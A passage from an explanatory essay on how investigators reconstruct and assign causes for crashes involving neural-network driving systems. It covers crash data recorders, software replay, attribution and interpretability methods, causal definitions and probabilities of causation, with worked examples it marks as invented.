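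These reports also provide little direct evidence of how a driving network fails in rare weather such as dense fog. The Williston crash happened on a clear afternoon, the Tempe crash on a dry, lit road, and the Ford crashes in darkness. Of the accidents described here, only Air France 447 began with weather affecting a sensor, and it involved no learned software.

Hindsight is another difficulty. In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, a study of the Tempe crash, Appicharla (2024) warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what they would have foreseen. Such studies also rely heavily on the official accident report, so they may have the same gaps.

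Uber's one-second pause before braking looks reckless after Herzberg's death, particularly because the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began, but unnecessary braking is dangerous too. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those cars had braked unnecessarily. The pause made this crash worse, but we can't tell whether it made the fleet more dangerous overall without that figure and the number of false alarms the pause suppressed.

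## Reconstructing what a network did in an accident

Investigators of the Williston and Tempe crashes depended largely on what the two cars had recorded to explain what happened. Someone investigating the hypothetical low-sun crash would also start with the records, then rerun the car's software on the recorded data, change one condition at a time, and look for the parts of the image or training data that led the network to miss the stopped vehicle.

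### What a crash recorder keeps

An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few measurements from the seconds before a severe crash. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), its main purpose is to help investigators understand how the vehicle moved, using data such as speed, braking and throttle position. US rules do not require manufacturers to install one, but a road-safety group told NHTSA that it estimates more than 99% of vehicles have one.

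The original US standard, from 2006, required five seconds of data from before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA later found that this was often too short to include the critical manoeuvres when cars crashed at intersections or left the road. In December 2024, it therefore raised the standard to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. At 65 miles per hour, the longer record covers the last 580 metres before the crash.

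Manufacturers objected that the longer record needs more memory, as well as larger capacitors to save the data if the crash cuts the power. The road-safety group replied that the change was minor. In May 2026, NHTSA gave the manufacturers more time. The standard now applies to a quarter of each large manufacturer's cars from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031.

In the low-sun crash, an EDR would show that neither the driver nor the system braked, but not what the camera recorded or what the network detected. If the car had hit a person, the EDR might not have saved a record, because EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags. Chen and Hynd (2025) note in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may not trigger a recording.

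The sample times are also imprecise. Under the US rule, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, a sample labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. The international standard, UN Regulation 160, excludes the location, date and time of the event, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An investigator needs all three to work out where the sun was. The police report will usually supply them, but a small error in the time matters for glare because the sun moves about one degree across the sky every four minutes.

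### What the storage system for automated driving adds

A car that drives itself for part of a journey needs a record of who was driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. It requires a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). As amended up to its fourth amendment, the regulation, which UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe) administers, lists the events that the DSSAD must log. They include:

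- switching the system on or off, and how the driver did it
- a demand that the driver take over, and the reason for it
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a severe failure of the vehicle or the system
- a detected collision

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason, if there is one, the date, and the time to within one second. The software version in use at the time must also be identifiable. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. According to a note in the regulation, 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of use.

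Suppose the low-sun car had such a system and such a recorder. The log would show that the system was on and that the car detected a collision, but the regulation does not require an entry for the vehicle the system failed to detect. The regulation does require the system to cope with conditions that shorten its detection range, for instance by slowing down in poor visibility, but its list of events to log does not include poor visibility. If the runtime monitor had recognised the glare and asked the driver to take over, the log would contain that demand, but if the monitor had missed the glare, the log would show nothing unusual until the crash.

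A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 36 metres in one second, so an error of one second also makes the log too imprecise to place the car relative to a hazard. The log was not designed to do this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the drafting of vehicle regulations, a UN working party agreed that investigators could use DSSAD data for questions of liability, but that this was not its main purpose.

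UN Regulation 185, a new regulation on automated driving systems in general, would add much more. It also requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month. But under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, participating countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

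GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a recorder that logs events and, around a trigger such as a collision, continuously records data on the vehicle's movement and sensors. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also calls for access to the data through an interface that follows a public standard. At Williston, only Tesla had the software to read the car's data.

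Images would help a great deal, because an investigator could see whether a person would have recognised the stopped vehicle through the glare. But the recording may still differ from the network's input if the recorder shrinks or compresses the images or keeps only some of the frames.

### Why raw data are often missing

One reason is the volume of camera data. A two-megapixel camera that takes 30 frames a second at 12 bits per pixel produces 90 megabytes a second, so eight such cameras produce about 14 gigabytes in 20 seconds. Thirty ordinary measurements of two bytes each, taken ten times a second, produce 12 kilobytes in the same time.

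The network's internal states take up even more space, but a recorder can usually omit them because anyone with the exact input and the weights can recalculate them. The exception is a network that carries information from one video frame to the next. Its output at the moment of the crash may depend on a frame from ten seconds earlier, so the recording has to go back at least that far or include the network's state at the start of the recording.

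*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, cites criticism that existing event data recorders store too little to reconstruct a vehicle's behaviour before and after an accident. It also describes a "Smart Black Box" that saves more detailed data when something valuable happens. The recorder has to recognise such events, however, which is harder for a near miss with a vehicle the network never detected than for a collision. Better records become more important as drivers disappear, because the driving system could then be the only witness, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out.

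### Logging duties for other AI systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

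These duties do not apply directly to a car's perception network. Article 2 of the Act leaves motor vehicles and civil aircraft largely to their own approval rules, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new ones. The duties can apply to a safety component that manages road traffic, under Annex III, but even then a log of events need not contain the sensor data required for a replay.

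*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a more useful record for robots, an "ethical black box". It would store sampled and compressed camera images, other sensor readings, and the high-level decisions of the robot's software. New data would overwrite the oldest. For speech, it would ideally keep both the raw sound and the text from the robot's speech recogniser.

If a car stored its camera images along with the network's list of detected objects, an investigator could compare the two. But if the car saves only some of the images and compresses them, they may be too poor to replay exactly what the network did.

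### Running the software again

Replay means feeding the recorded sensor data into the software again. A network with fixed weights should then miss the stopped vehicle again, and the investigator can inspect every intermediate result. To work, the replay has to match the original run in much more than the weights.

The DSSAD identifies the software version, but investigators can rerun that version only if someone archived it. They need the compiled program as well as the weights, because compiling the same weights twice can produce slightly different programs. Tools that compile a network for a car's chip may time several ways of doing each calculation and keep the fastest, which can differ from one compilation to the next.

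The investigator also needs the calibration, the stored values that describe where each camera points. If a camera points one degree away from its stored direction, the car misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by 0.9 metres, about a quarter of a lane. A crash can bend the camera's mounting, so measurements on the wreck cannot replace the values the car was using.

Timing can change the result even if every image is intact. Cameras, lidar and software modules deliver data at different rates, and planning software typically uses the latest data it has received. If the car's computer was overloaded and perception took 200 milliseconds instead of 50, the planner worked with an older picture of the road. A replay on a faster computer would not reproduce this delay. *ACAV* (2024), a method for analysing recordings of accidents, therefore begins by selecting and aligning the messages from the map,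 localisation, perception, prediction and planning modules.

Parallel computation causes a subtler problem because computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order can vary between runs unless engineers force it to stay the same.

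Real processors keep far more digits, so the differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a confidence score is very close to a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.5000001 produces a box and 0.4999999 does not. Software that tracks objects over time may then treat the following frames differently too.

Investigators can check whether a replay is faithful by running the drive unchanged and comparing the results with the car's own log. If the log contains the objects the car detected, a close match is good evidence that the replay is faithful. If it contains only speed and braking, a match is weaker evidence, because many different sequences of internal states could have produced the same record. Investigators can also repeat the replay. If the network misses an object in all 100 runs, that suggests a stable error, while missing it in only 60 suggests that timing or rounding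 affected the outcome.

Usually only the manufacturer has everything needed for a replay, which is one reason NHTSA has asked Tesla for software versions, video and logs from individual crashes.

### What simulation adds and distorts

Replay works well for perception, but it fails once a change makes the car drive differently. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 kilometres per hour, and in the replay a modified network brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car should be 3 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 12 metres behind after two, but the recorded images still show the view from the original position. Only a simulator can then generate the images the cameras would have recorded.

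A simulator can also change the sunlight, thicken the fog or move a van, and it records the true position of every object. But its light is a model of the real light. He and colleagues, for example, represented fog on the runway by lowering the contrast of the whole image, so the fog, like that in ImageNet-C, did not vary with distance. A simulator may also omit the reflections that sunlight causes inside a particular lens, and simulated drivers may react differently from the people who were there.

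An investigator can test for such distortions by simulating the actual accident first. If the network gives the stopped vehicle a score of 0.3 in the recorded image and 0.7 in the simulated copy, the simulator has left out something that contributed to the miss. Any experiment with the simulated glare would then examine a different failure.

Simulated accidents are also useful for testing investigators' tools, because researchers can create accidents with known causes. For *ACAV*, researchers ran an automatic test generator for two days on Apollo, an open-source driving system, and 131 of the resulting 1,260 test cases ended in an accident. But a simulated test gives a tool complete messages from every module, which few real crashes would provide.

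### Changing one thing at a time

With a working replay, the investigator can test the effect of changing a single setting. The simplest change is to lower the detection threshold, because the image stays the same. If the network gave the stopped vehicle a score of 0.31 and the threshold was 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 would have put the vehicle on the object list. The investigator should also test the lower threshold on ordinary drives, since it may add so many false detections that no manufacturer could have used it.

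Removing the glare is harder, because somebody has to decide what the image would have looked like without it. Software can restore much of the original if the glare only reduced the contrast. But if the glare saturated the pixels, the information is gone and the editor has to paint in a vehicle, so if the network then detects a vehicle, that shows only that it recognises the painted one.

The edited image may also be an OOD input. Editing can leave unnatural edges, missing noise or shadows that do not match the sky, and the network may respond to these instead of the missing glare. Control edits help to separate the two effects. The scores below are invented, with a threshold of 0.5:

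| Image | Score for the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| Original, with glare | 0.31 |
| Glare removed | 0.82 |
| Same kind of edit on an empty patch of road | 0.33 |
| Photograph of the same scene, without glare | 0.85 |
| The same photograph, with glare added | 0.36 |

The third row makes it unlikely that editing alone raised the score. The last two rows test the opposite change, adding glare to a real, clear photograph. If all the results agree, glare is a good explanation for the low score. If adding glare had left the score at 0.80, the investigator would have to suspect the editing or look for another difference between the scenes.

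### Which part of the image mattered

In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* observed that it may be hard, though not impossible, to find out which feature of a photo led a system to misrecognise an object. Feature attribution methods try to do this by scoring every pixel's contribution to the output. A widely used one, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a neutral baseline x′, often a black image. The score of pixel i is

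(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method gradually changes the baseline into the real image and adds up how strongly the output f responds to each pixel as it does so. The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, so a black van would seem to contribute nothing, however important it was.

When a network misses a vehicle, there is no bounding box to explain, so the investigator has to choose a substitute, such as the network's vehicle score at the place where the box should have been. A different choice may produce a different saliency map.

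Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the second trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized. These maps mostly traced the edges in the picture. An investigator could easily mistake an outline of the van for evidence that the network had used it.

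Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map is informative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out that uninformative, noise-like maps can do well on tests of this kind, because such maps change whenever the network's weights do.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) found a more basic limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.

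Suppose a network's only input is the amount of glare, from 0 to 1, and its confidence that a vehicle is present is 0.9 without glare and 0.3 at the level in the crash, 1. Completeness requires the score for glare to be 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. If confidence falls steadily as glare increases, slightly less glare in the crash would have raised it. If confidence instead drops to 0.2 at a glare level of 0.8 and then recovers to 0.3, slightly less glare would have lowered it. The score is −0.6 in both cases, so it can't show which way the confidence would have moved.

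Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for reasonably flexible kinds of model, including neural networks of moderate size, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like this one. The theorem shows only that the methods can fail, so they may still work on many real networks. It also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform complicated attribution methods. In the example, one more run with slightly less glare would answer the question.

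### Looking inside the network

Other researchers study the network's internal signals. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that learns to describe these signals as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In a driving network, one feature might respond to wheels and another to glare. If suppressing the glare feature made the network detect the stopped vehicle, that would explain the failure fairly directly. Most tests so far have used language models, so their results apply to driving only by analogy.

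Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same signals from a language model with different random seeds. For one large autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Two investigators could therefore find different features in the same network, which gives little reason for confidence in a reconstruction based on those features.

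*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo's first test to sparse autoencoders. The features received similar automatic ratings for how understandable they were, whether the network was trained or random. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to classify text under difficult conditions, including covariate shift, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. The features are useful in some cases, but to explain a crash, an investigator would have to show that suppressing a feature changes the output on many similar images, and that suppressing an unrelated feature to the same degree does not. Suppression can also put the network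 into a state that no real image would produce, a problem it shares with edited photographs.

### Which training examples mattered

Training-data attribution estimates how the output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Retraining without each example would take millions of training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from classical statistics. Removing example z from n training examples changes the loss on a test image t by approximately

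(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here the gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) describe how the loss on each image responds to small changes in the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means the example helped, because the loss on the test image would have been higher without it.

In simple models, the shortcut is accurate. Suppose a model's only weight is the average of 100 numbers. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 30. The formula predicts that removing the 30 lowers the weight by 20/100 = 0.200. The actual drop is 0.202.

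The formula for influence functions assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, with a curvature that determines the weights uniquely. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. The formula also uses the Hessian, which has 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that they depended on details such as the network's width and the training settings.

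Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) partly defended influence functions in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They showed that the method approximates the effect of adjusting the finished network while keeping it close to its present weights and predictions, rather than the effect of retraining it. This can help engineers find mislabelled images, but investigators cannot use it to determine what a network trained without those images would have done.

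Chance differences between training runs make even that question hard to answer. Jordan's 60,000 networks were trained on the same data but got different images wrong, so variation due to the random seed can easily hide the effect of one training example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid this problem in *MAGIC* by holding the training run fixed and calculating how its result depends on each example. Their estimates are much closer to the true effects than earlier ones, but the calculation has to go back through the whole training run, and only the manufacturer is likely to have the necessary code and data.

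### Looking for images that are not there

Suppose the crash happened in fog, and the investigator suspects that the network saw too few foggy images in training. The influence formula can identify a misleading photograph in the dataset, but it can't identify missing ones because it ranks only the examples that are there.

The investigator could use the formula to estimate the effect of adding an invented foggy image to the training data, but the estimate would depend on the image chosen, and one image would hardly change a large network. Multiplying the estimate by 10,000 to approximate adding 10,000 such images is not reliable either, because the formula holds only for small changes.

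Even establishing that a dataset has no images of fog takes work if the images have no weather labels. Suppose an inspector checks 3,000 randomly chosen images and finds no fog. By the rule of three, fog could still appear in 0.1% of the dataset, which is 10,000 images out of 10 million. A program can search every image, but it may miss fog that is hard to recognise.

The most direct test is to train the network with and without added foggy images, as the researchers did with strong cyclones for the forecasting network. One copy of each is not enough, because results can vary with the random seed. If 9 of 10 copies trained with the extra fog detected the vehicle and only 2 of 10 trained without it did, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. This would show that more fog in the training data makes detection more likely, but the test would take 20 full training runs.

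### Finding a pattern without explaining the internals

An engineer could argue that investigators do not need to understand the network. If replays on hundreds of variants show that it misses stopped vehicles whenever the sun is straight ahead and within five degrees of the horizon, the manufacturer knows which condition to fix or avoid. NHTSA's track tests after Williston similarly revealed a general weakness with crossing vehicles without analysis of the software's internals.

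This is the most practical approach available, and it fits the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues. Its main drawback is the number of combinations. Six factors with five levels each give 15,625 variants, which take about 11 days to run at one minute each.

He and colleagues reduced the amount of testing needed for the runway-steering network. Their tool fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next ones, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Each run of the brightness and contrast tests used 1,500 consecutive images. The boundary was irregular, so a limit on brightness or contrast alone would have misclassified some conditions. They could map the boundary without knowing how the network estimated the aircraft's position.

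Such a map covers only the factors that someone chose to vary. Tests of brightness and contrast would not have revealed the wing's shadow, which appeared when the researchers varied the time of day. The map also applies to only one version of the software, and to real roads only as far as the simulated or edited images resemble them. For the low-sun crash, the investigator would therefore want some variants to be real recordings from the same model of camera, at similar sun angles, with a vehicle stopped ahead.

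## Moving from a reconstruction to a cause

Suppose investigators of the low-sun crash have a complete reconstruction. The replay matches the car's log, the control edits consistently show that glare lowered the network's score for the stopped vehicle, and the manufacturer has retrained the network with more low-sun images to test their effect. The investigators then know what happened and what would have happened under several changes, but they still have to decide which changes identify causes and how sure they need to be.

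### Five causes of one crash

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as the claim that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident. Experiments on networks mostly support general claims, but an accident report needs a claim about one crash.

The standard legal tool for this is the but-for test, which calls something a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here it is applied to five features of the low-sun crash, with invented results:

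| Feature | Alternative | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | The same road under cloud | The network detects the vehicle |
| Few low-sun training images | 50,000 more of them | 9 of 10 retrained copies detect the vehicle |
| High alarm threshold | A lower one | A warning comes four seconds earlier and the driver brakes |
| Cameras only | A radar as well | The car brakes |
| Inattentive driver | A driver watching the road | The driver brakes |

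All five pass the test, though the training data passes only with a probability of about 90%. All five can be causes without contradiction. In one of Halpern's examples, a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, and both events are causes of the fire. But the test cannot divide a crash into shares among its causes. Either removing the glare or lowering the threshold prevents the whole crash, so anyone who calls the glare "60% responsible" is relying on some other idea, such as blame.

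The results also depend on which alternative the system is compared with. An attentive driver might have been dazzled by the same sun. The Tesla at Williston had a radar and still did not brake, so the claim that radar would have prevented the crash is about a particular radar and the software that uses it.

The test also counts too many things as causes. The crash would not have happened without the stopped vehicle, but it also would not have happened if the driver had set out at a different hour. Halpern discusses an extension, developed with Hitchcock, that excludes alternatives less normal than what actually happened. This would rule out a comparison with a freak event, but not with setting out an hour later, which is normal. Investigators have to exclude the departure time on practical grounds, because nobody can prevent crashes by advising drivers not to leave at times that would lead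 to a crash.

### When two faults are each enough

In a variant of this case, the sun saturated the pixels that should have shown the vehicle, so no network could have found it. The network had also trained on so few low-sun images that it would have missed the vehicle even with a better exposure. The company that trained the network can truthfully say that more training data would not have prevented the miss, and the camera supplier can truthfully say the same of a better camera. Because correcting either fault alone would have made no difference, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

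Halpern and Pearl have proposed several definitions of cause to deal with such cases. In Halpern's modified version, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses, investigators first write down a model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. A set of facts X is then a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

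- X and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome would not have happened if X had been different while some other variables, possibly none, stayed at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The simplest model of the changed case has one equation:

miss = saturated pixels OR too little training data

The miss disappears only if both faults are changed, so under the modified definition the two together are the cause and each is part of a cause. Under two earlier versions of the definition, each fault is a cause in its own right, because investigators can suppose that the other fault was absent. Under the modified version, they can only hold other variables at their actual values.

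This model leaves out the order of events. The saturation came first, and the network never received a usable image on which its poor training could matter. Halpern illustrates the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have done so a moment later, but most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. To capture the difference, the model needs another variable for what happened on the way:

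network failure = too little training data AND usable image

miss = saturated pixels OR network failure

Here, "network failure" means failing on a usable image, which did not happen in the actual crash. Investigators may therefore hold this variable at "no" and remove the saturation. The vehicle is then detected, so the saturation is a cause. If they remove the training fault instead, the pixels are still saturated and the vehicle still goes undetected, whatever else they hold fixed, so the training fault is neither a cause nor part of one.

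Whether the training data counts as a cause therefore depends on the causal model, even though the facts are the same. Halpern accepts this. His definition is always relative to a model, and he says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. For this crash, the second model seems better because it describes the order in which the car processes the image, and engineers can check it in a replay by looking for the vehicle in the raw pixels. But if the manufacturer fixed only the cause that this model identifies, it would install a better camera and its cars would still miss vehicles, so engineers have to fix both faults to prevent crashes.

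This difficulty is built into redundant systems. Suppose five networks vote by majority on whether there is a vehicle ahead, and all five miss it. No single miss passes the but-for test, because the other four networks would have outvoted one correct answer. Under the modified definition, any three of the misses together are a cause, because correcting three votes would change the result.

Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute the definition of a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes a rival definition and tests it on Halpern and Pearl's own examples. Its result differs from that of their modified definition on only one example, where Halpern agrees that his definition gives the wrong answer. Under some other accounts, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Each fault in the simple model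 would then be a full cause, since each suffices for the miss. The choice of definition matters to a court deciding whether one supplier "caused" the harm, but an engineer would fix both faults under either definition.

One of Halpern's harder examples applies to claims that a safety system prevented a crash. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, and under all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival. Similarly, a driver may read his phone only because he trusts the car to warn him, and then brake in time when it does. The manufacturer could count this as a prevented crash, although the driver would have been watching the road without the system. Halpern says that taking normality into account can deal with his example, but a count of successful warnings leaves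 normality out.

### The probability of necessity

A replay can show whether the network would have detected the vehicle, but not whether this particular driver would have responded to an earlier warning. For questions like that, investigators may have to rely on crash rates in groups of similar cars. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much can be concluded from such rates.

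The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that a crash would not have happened without the defect, given that the defect was present and the crash did happen. It is the but-for test with a probability attached. Let r₁ be the crash rate per encounter with low sun for cars that have the defect, and r₀ the rate for cars without it. If r₁ is the higher of the two and there is no confounding,

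(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

No confounding means that cars with the defect and cars without it would have had the same crash rate if none had the defect, as if it had been assigned at random.

Suppose there are 9 crashes per million encounters with the defect and 3 without it. PN is then between 67% and 100%. At most three of the nine crashes would have happened without the defect, so the defect was necessary for at least six. The upper bound is 100% because the three crashes that happen without the defect may occur in different encounters from the nine. For example, if the defect is a high alarm threshold, it suppresses false alarms, which can startle drivers into braking and being hit from behind. The threshold could then cause all nine crashes and prevent three others.

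With rates of 5 and 3, PN is between 40% and 100%. The defect may have been necessary in anywhere from two to all five of the five crashes, so a court cannot tell from these rates whether it more likely than not caused a particular crash. More data of the same kind would not narrow these bounds, which hold even if both rates are known exactly.

If we assume that the defect never prevents a crash, PN equals the lower bound, which is 67% in the first example and 40% in the second. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is plausible for a scratched lens but doubtful for a high alarm threshold. Knowing how the defect works can also narrow the bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can do this.

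Courts have often used a simpler rule, holding the defendant responsible if the risk with the exposure is more than twice the risk without it. The formula only partly supports this rule. PN must be above 50% if the ratio of the two risks is above 2 and there is no confounding, but it may also be above 50% when the ratio is below 2, as in the second example, unless monotonicity holds.

Confounding can cause a larger error than either gap. Suppose the cars with the defect are mostly in a region with worse roads, where they would have had 7 crashes per million encounters even without it. Then the defect accounts for only 2 of their 9 crashes per million encounters. If the defect never prevents a crash, PN is 22%, although a comparison with cars elsewhere suggested at least 67%.

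### Why the rates are usually missing

Rare conditions seldom produce enough crashes for this calculation. If each group of cars had a million encounters with low sun, and investigators counted 9 crashes in one group and 3 in the other, the true ratio of the crash rates could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 17. The lower bound on PN could then be anywhere from 0 to 94%. If the true ratio is 3, investigators would need about 100 crashes across both groups, or almost nine million encounters per group, to show with 95% confidence that the ratio exceeds 2.

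Investigators also need to know how often cars encountered these conditions, but the public record of the Tesla inquiry does not include mileage in fog or glare. NHTSA reports Tesla's estimate that a later update may have affected three of the nine crashes, but that estimate is a judgement about individual crashes and cannot replace the missing crash rates.

If every car in a fleet runs the same version of the software, there are no cars without the defect to compare against. Cars with an older or newer version differ in many other ways, because a typical update changes more than the alarm threshold. A manufacturer could create a fair comparison by sending an update to a random half of its cars first. If the update fixes a known danger, this would deliberately leave the other half exposed, which is hard to justify for longer than a normal gradual release takes. Even then, waiting for 100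 crashes would usually take far too long. Near misses and late warnings are more common, so researchers could get an answer sooner by counting those, if the cars record them.

### "The input was out-of-distribution"

A company without crash rates may explain a failure by saying that the input was out-of-distribution. This explanation can easily be circular. If the only evidence that an image was out-of-distribution is that the network got it wrong, the explanation only restates the error.

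The description of the image also matters. No training set contains exactly the same pixels, so in one sense every new image is unfamiliar. Described as "a car on a road in daylight", the same image is about as familiar as an image can be. To say anything definite, the company has to specify the training distribution in terms that someone else can check, for instance: "Of ten million training images, 40 show a stopped vehicle with the sun less than five degrees above the horizon." It also has to name a test that could have shown the explanation to be wrong:

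| Test | Supports the explanation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Count similar training images | A few dozen | Hundreds of thousands |
| Run the network on other low-sun images and on similar scenes without low sun | Many more misses in low sun | About as many misses in both |
| Retrain several copies with low-sun images added | Most now detect the vehicle | They miss it as often as before |
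| Inspect the raw pixels | The vehicle is visible | Saturation has removed it |

The first test is not enough by itself, because an unfamiliar input does not always cause a failure. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues studied had no fog in their training images, yet their average scores hardly fell in fog. To explain a failure, investigators also have to show that the unfamiliarity contributed to it. A high score from an OOD monitor does not show this, since monitors often give conflicting results and some react to harmless changes.

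Gaps in the training data are a more convincing explanation for the runway-steering network's failures, because its data specifically lacked afternoon images. The explanation is more convincing still for the forecasting network trained without strong cyclones, because the researchers could compare it with a copy whose training data included them.

Even a well-supported explanation of this kind does not excuse the company. Low sun occurs on every clear day, so if it was rare in the training data, the cause was how the company collected the data. The inquiry then shifts from the network to the people who chose its training images, and to whoever allowed the car to drive in conditions those images did not cover.

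### One decisive cause or many

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that looking for a single root cause is a mistake. Any chain of events leading to an accident can be traced further back, and the point where an analyst stops, often the machine's operator, is largely arbitrary. An accident can also happen when every component works as specified, because the components interact in a way nobody planned for. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which engineers, managers and regulators impose limits on what a system may do and need feedback to know whether those limits still hold.

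The Tempe crash supports Leveson's argument. The one-second pause before braking and the rule that discarded an object's previous positions both worked as Uber had designed them, so a search for a broken part would have missed them. In the low-sun case, an analyst following Leveson would ask why the threshold was high. Perhaps engineers raised it because drivers had complained about false alarms. The company would have heard those complaints every day but received none about the monitor's silent failures. If it replaced the threshold without changing that feedback, it would probably make a similar decision later.

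There is also a good case for naming a decisive cause. A recall needs a defect that engineers can repair, and a report with 30 contributing factors gives every organisation involved a reason to wait for the others. If each person's part is one of many, nobody may feel responsible. The systems view can also explain as little as the talk of unfamiliar inputs does, because any accident can be described as a failure of control. To avoid this, its users have to apply the but-for test again, by naming the missing control and showing that the accident would probably not have happened with it.

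The two approaches conflict less if "decisive" means decisive for a particular purpose. For the manufacturer of the low-sun car, the decisive cause may be the threshold, because the manufacturer can change it in every car within weeks. For a regulator, it may be the decision to sell a camera-only system without limiting its use in glare. The NTSB usually compromises by naming a probable cause and listing contributing factors, but the order matters because many readers will remember only what comes first, which at Tempe was the operator.

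### How sure each inquiry has to be

Safety investigators can act on a probable cause, or even a less certain one. After Qantas 72, Airbus could change its algorithm without knowing what had triggered the false readings. A mistaken recommendation may waste money or introduce a new risk, but it does not make anyone pay damages. A fairly low standard of proof is therefore reasonable, as long as investigators state which findings are uncertain.

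Investigators looking for a defect study a whole fleet, so they can reach a firm conclusion without explaining any single crash. Suppose cars with a defect encounter low sun 100 million times and crash 5 times per million encounters, compared with 3 without the defect. They have 500 crashes, 200 more than they would have had without the defect. A regulator that trusts these rates has a strong reason to demand a repair, even if it can't say which crashes the defect caused.

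In a civil claim, the court has to decide whether the defect caused the particular crash. Under the American standard, the claimant must show that this is more likely than not. If the defect never prevents a crash, the probability that it caused any one of the 500 crashes is 40%. On the statistics alone, every claim would then fail, including the 200 in which the defect did cause the crash. With rates of 9 and 3, there are 900 crashes and the probability is 67%, so every claim would succeed, including 300 for crashes that would have happened anyway. Courts try to avoid such results by looking for evidence about the individual crash, which the manufacturer usually holds in these cases.

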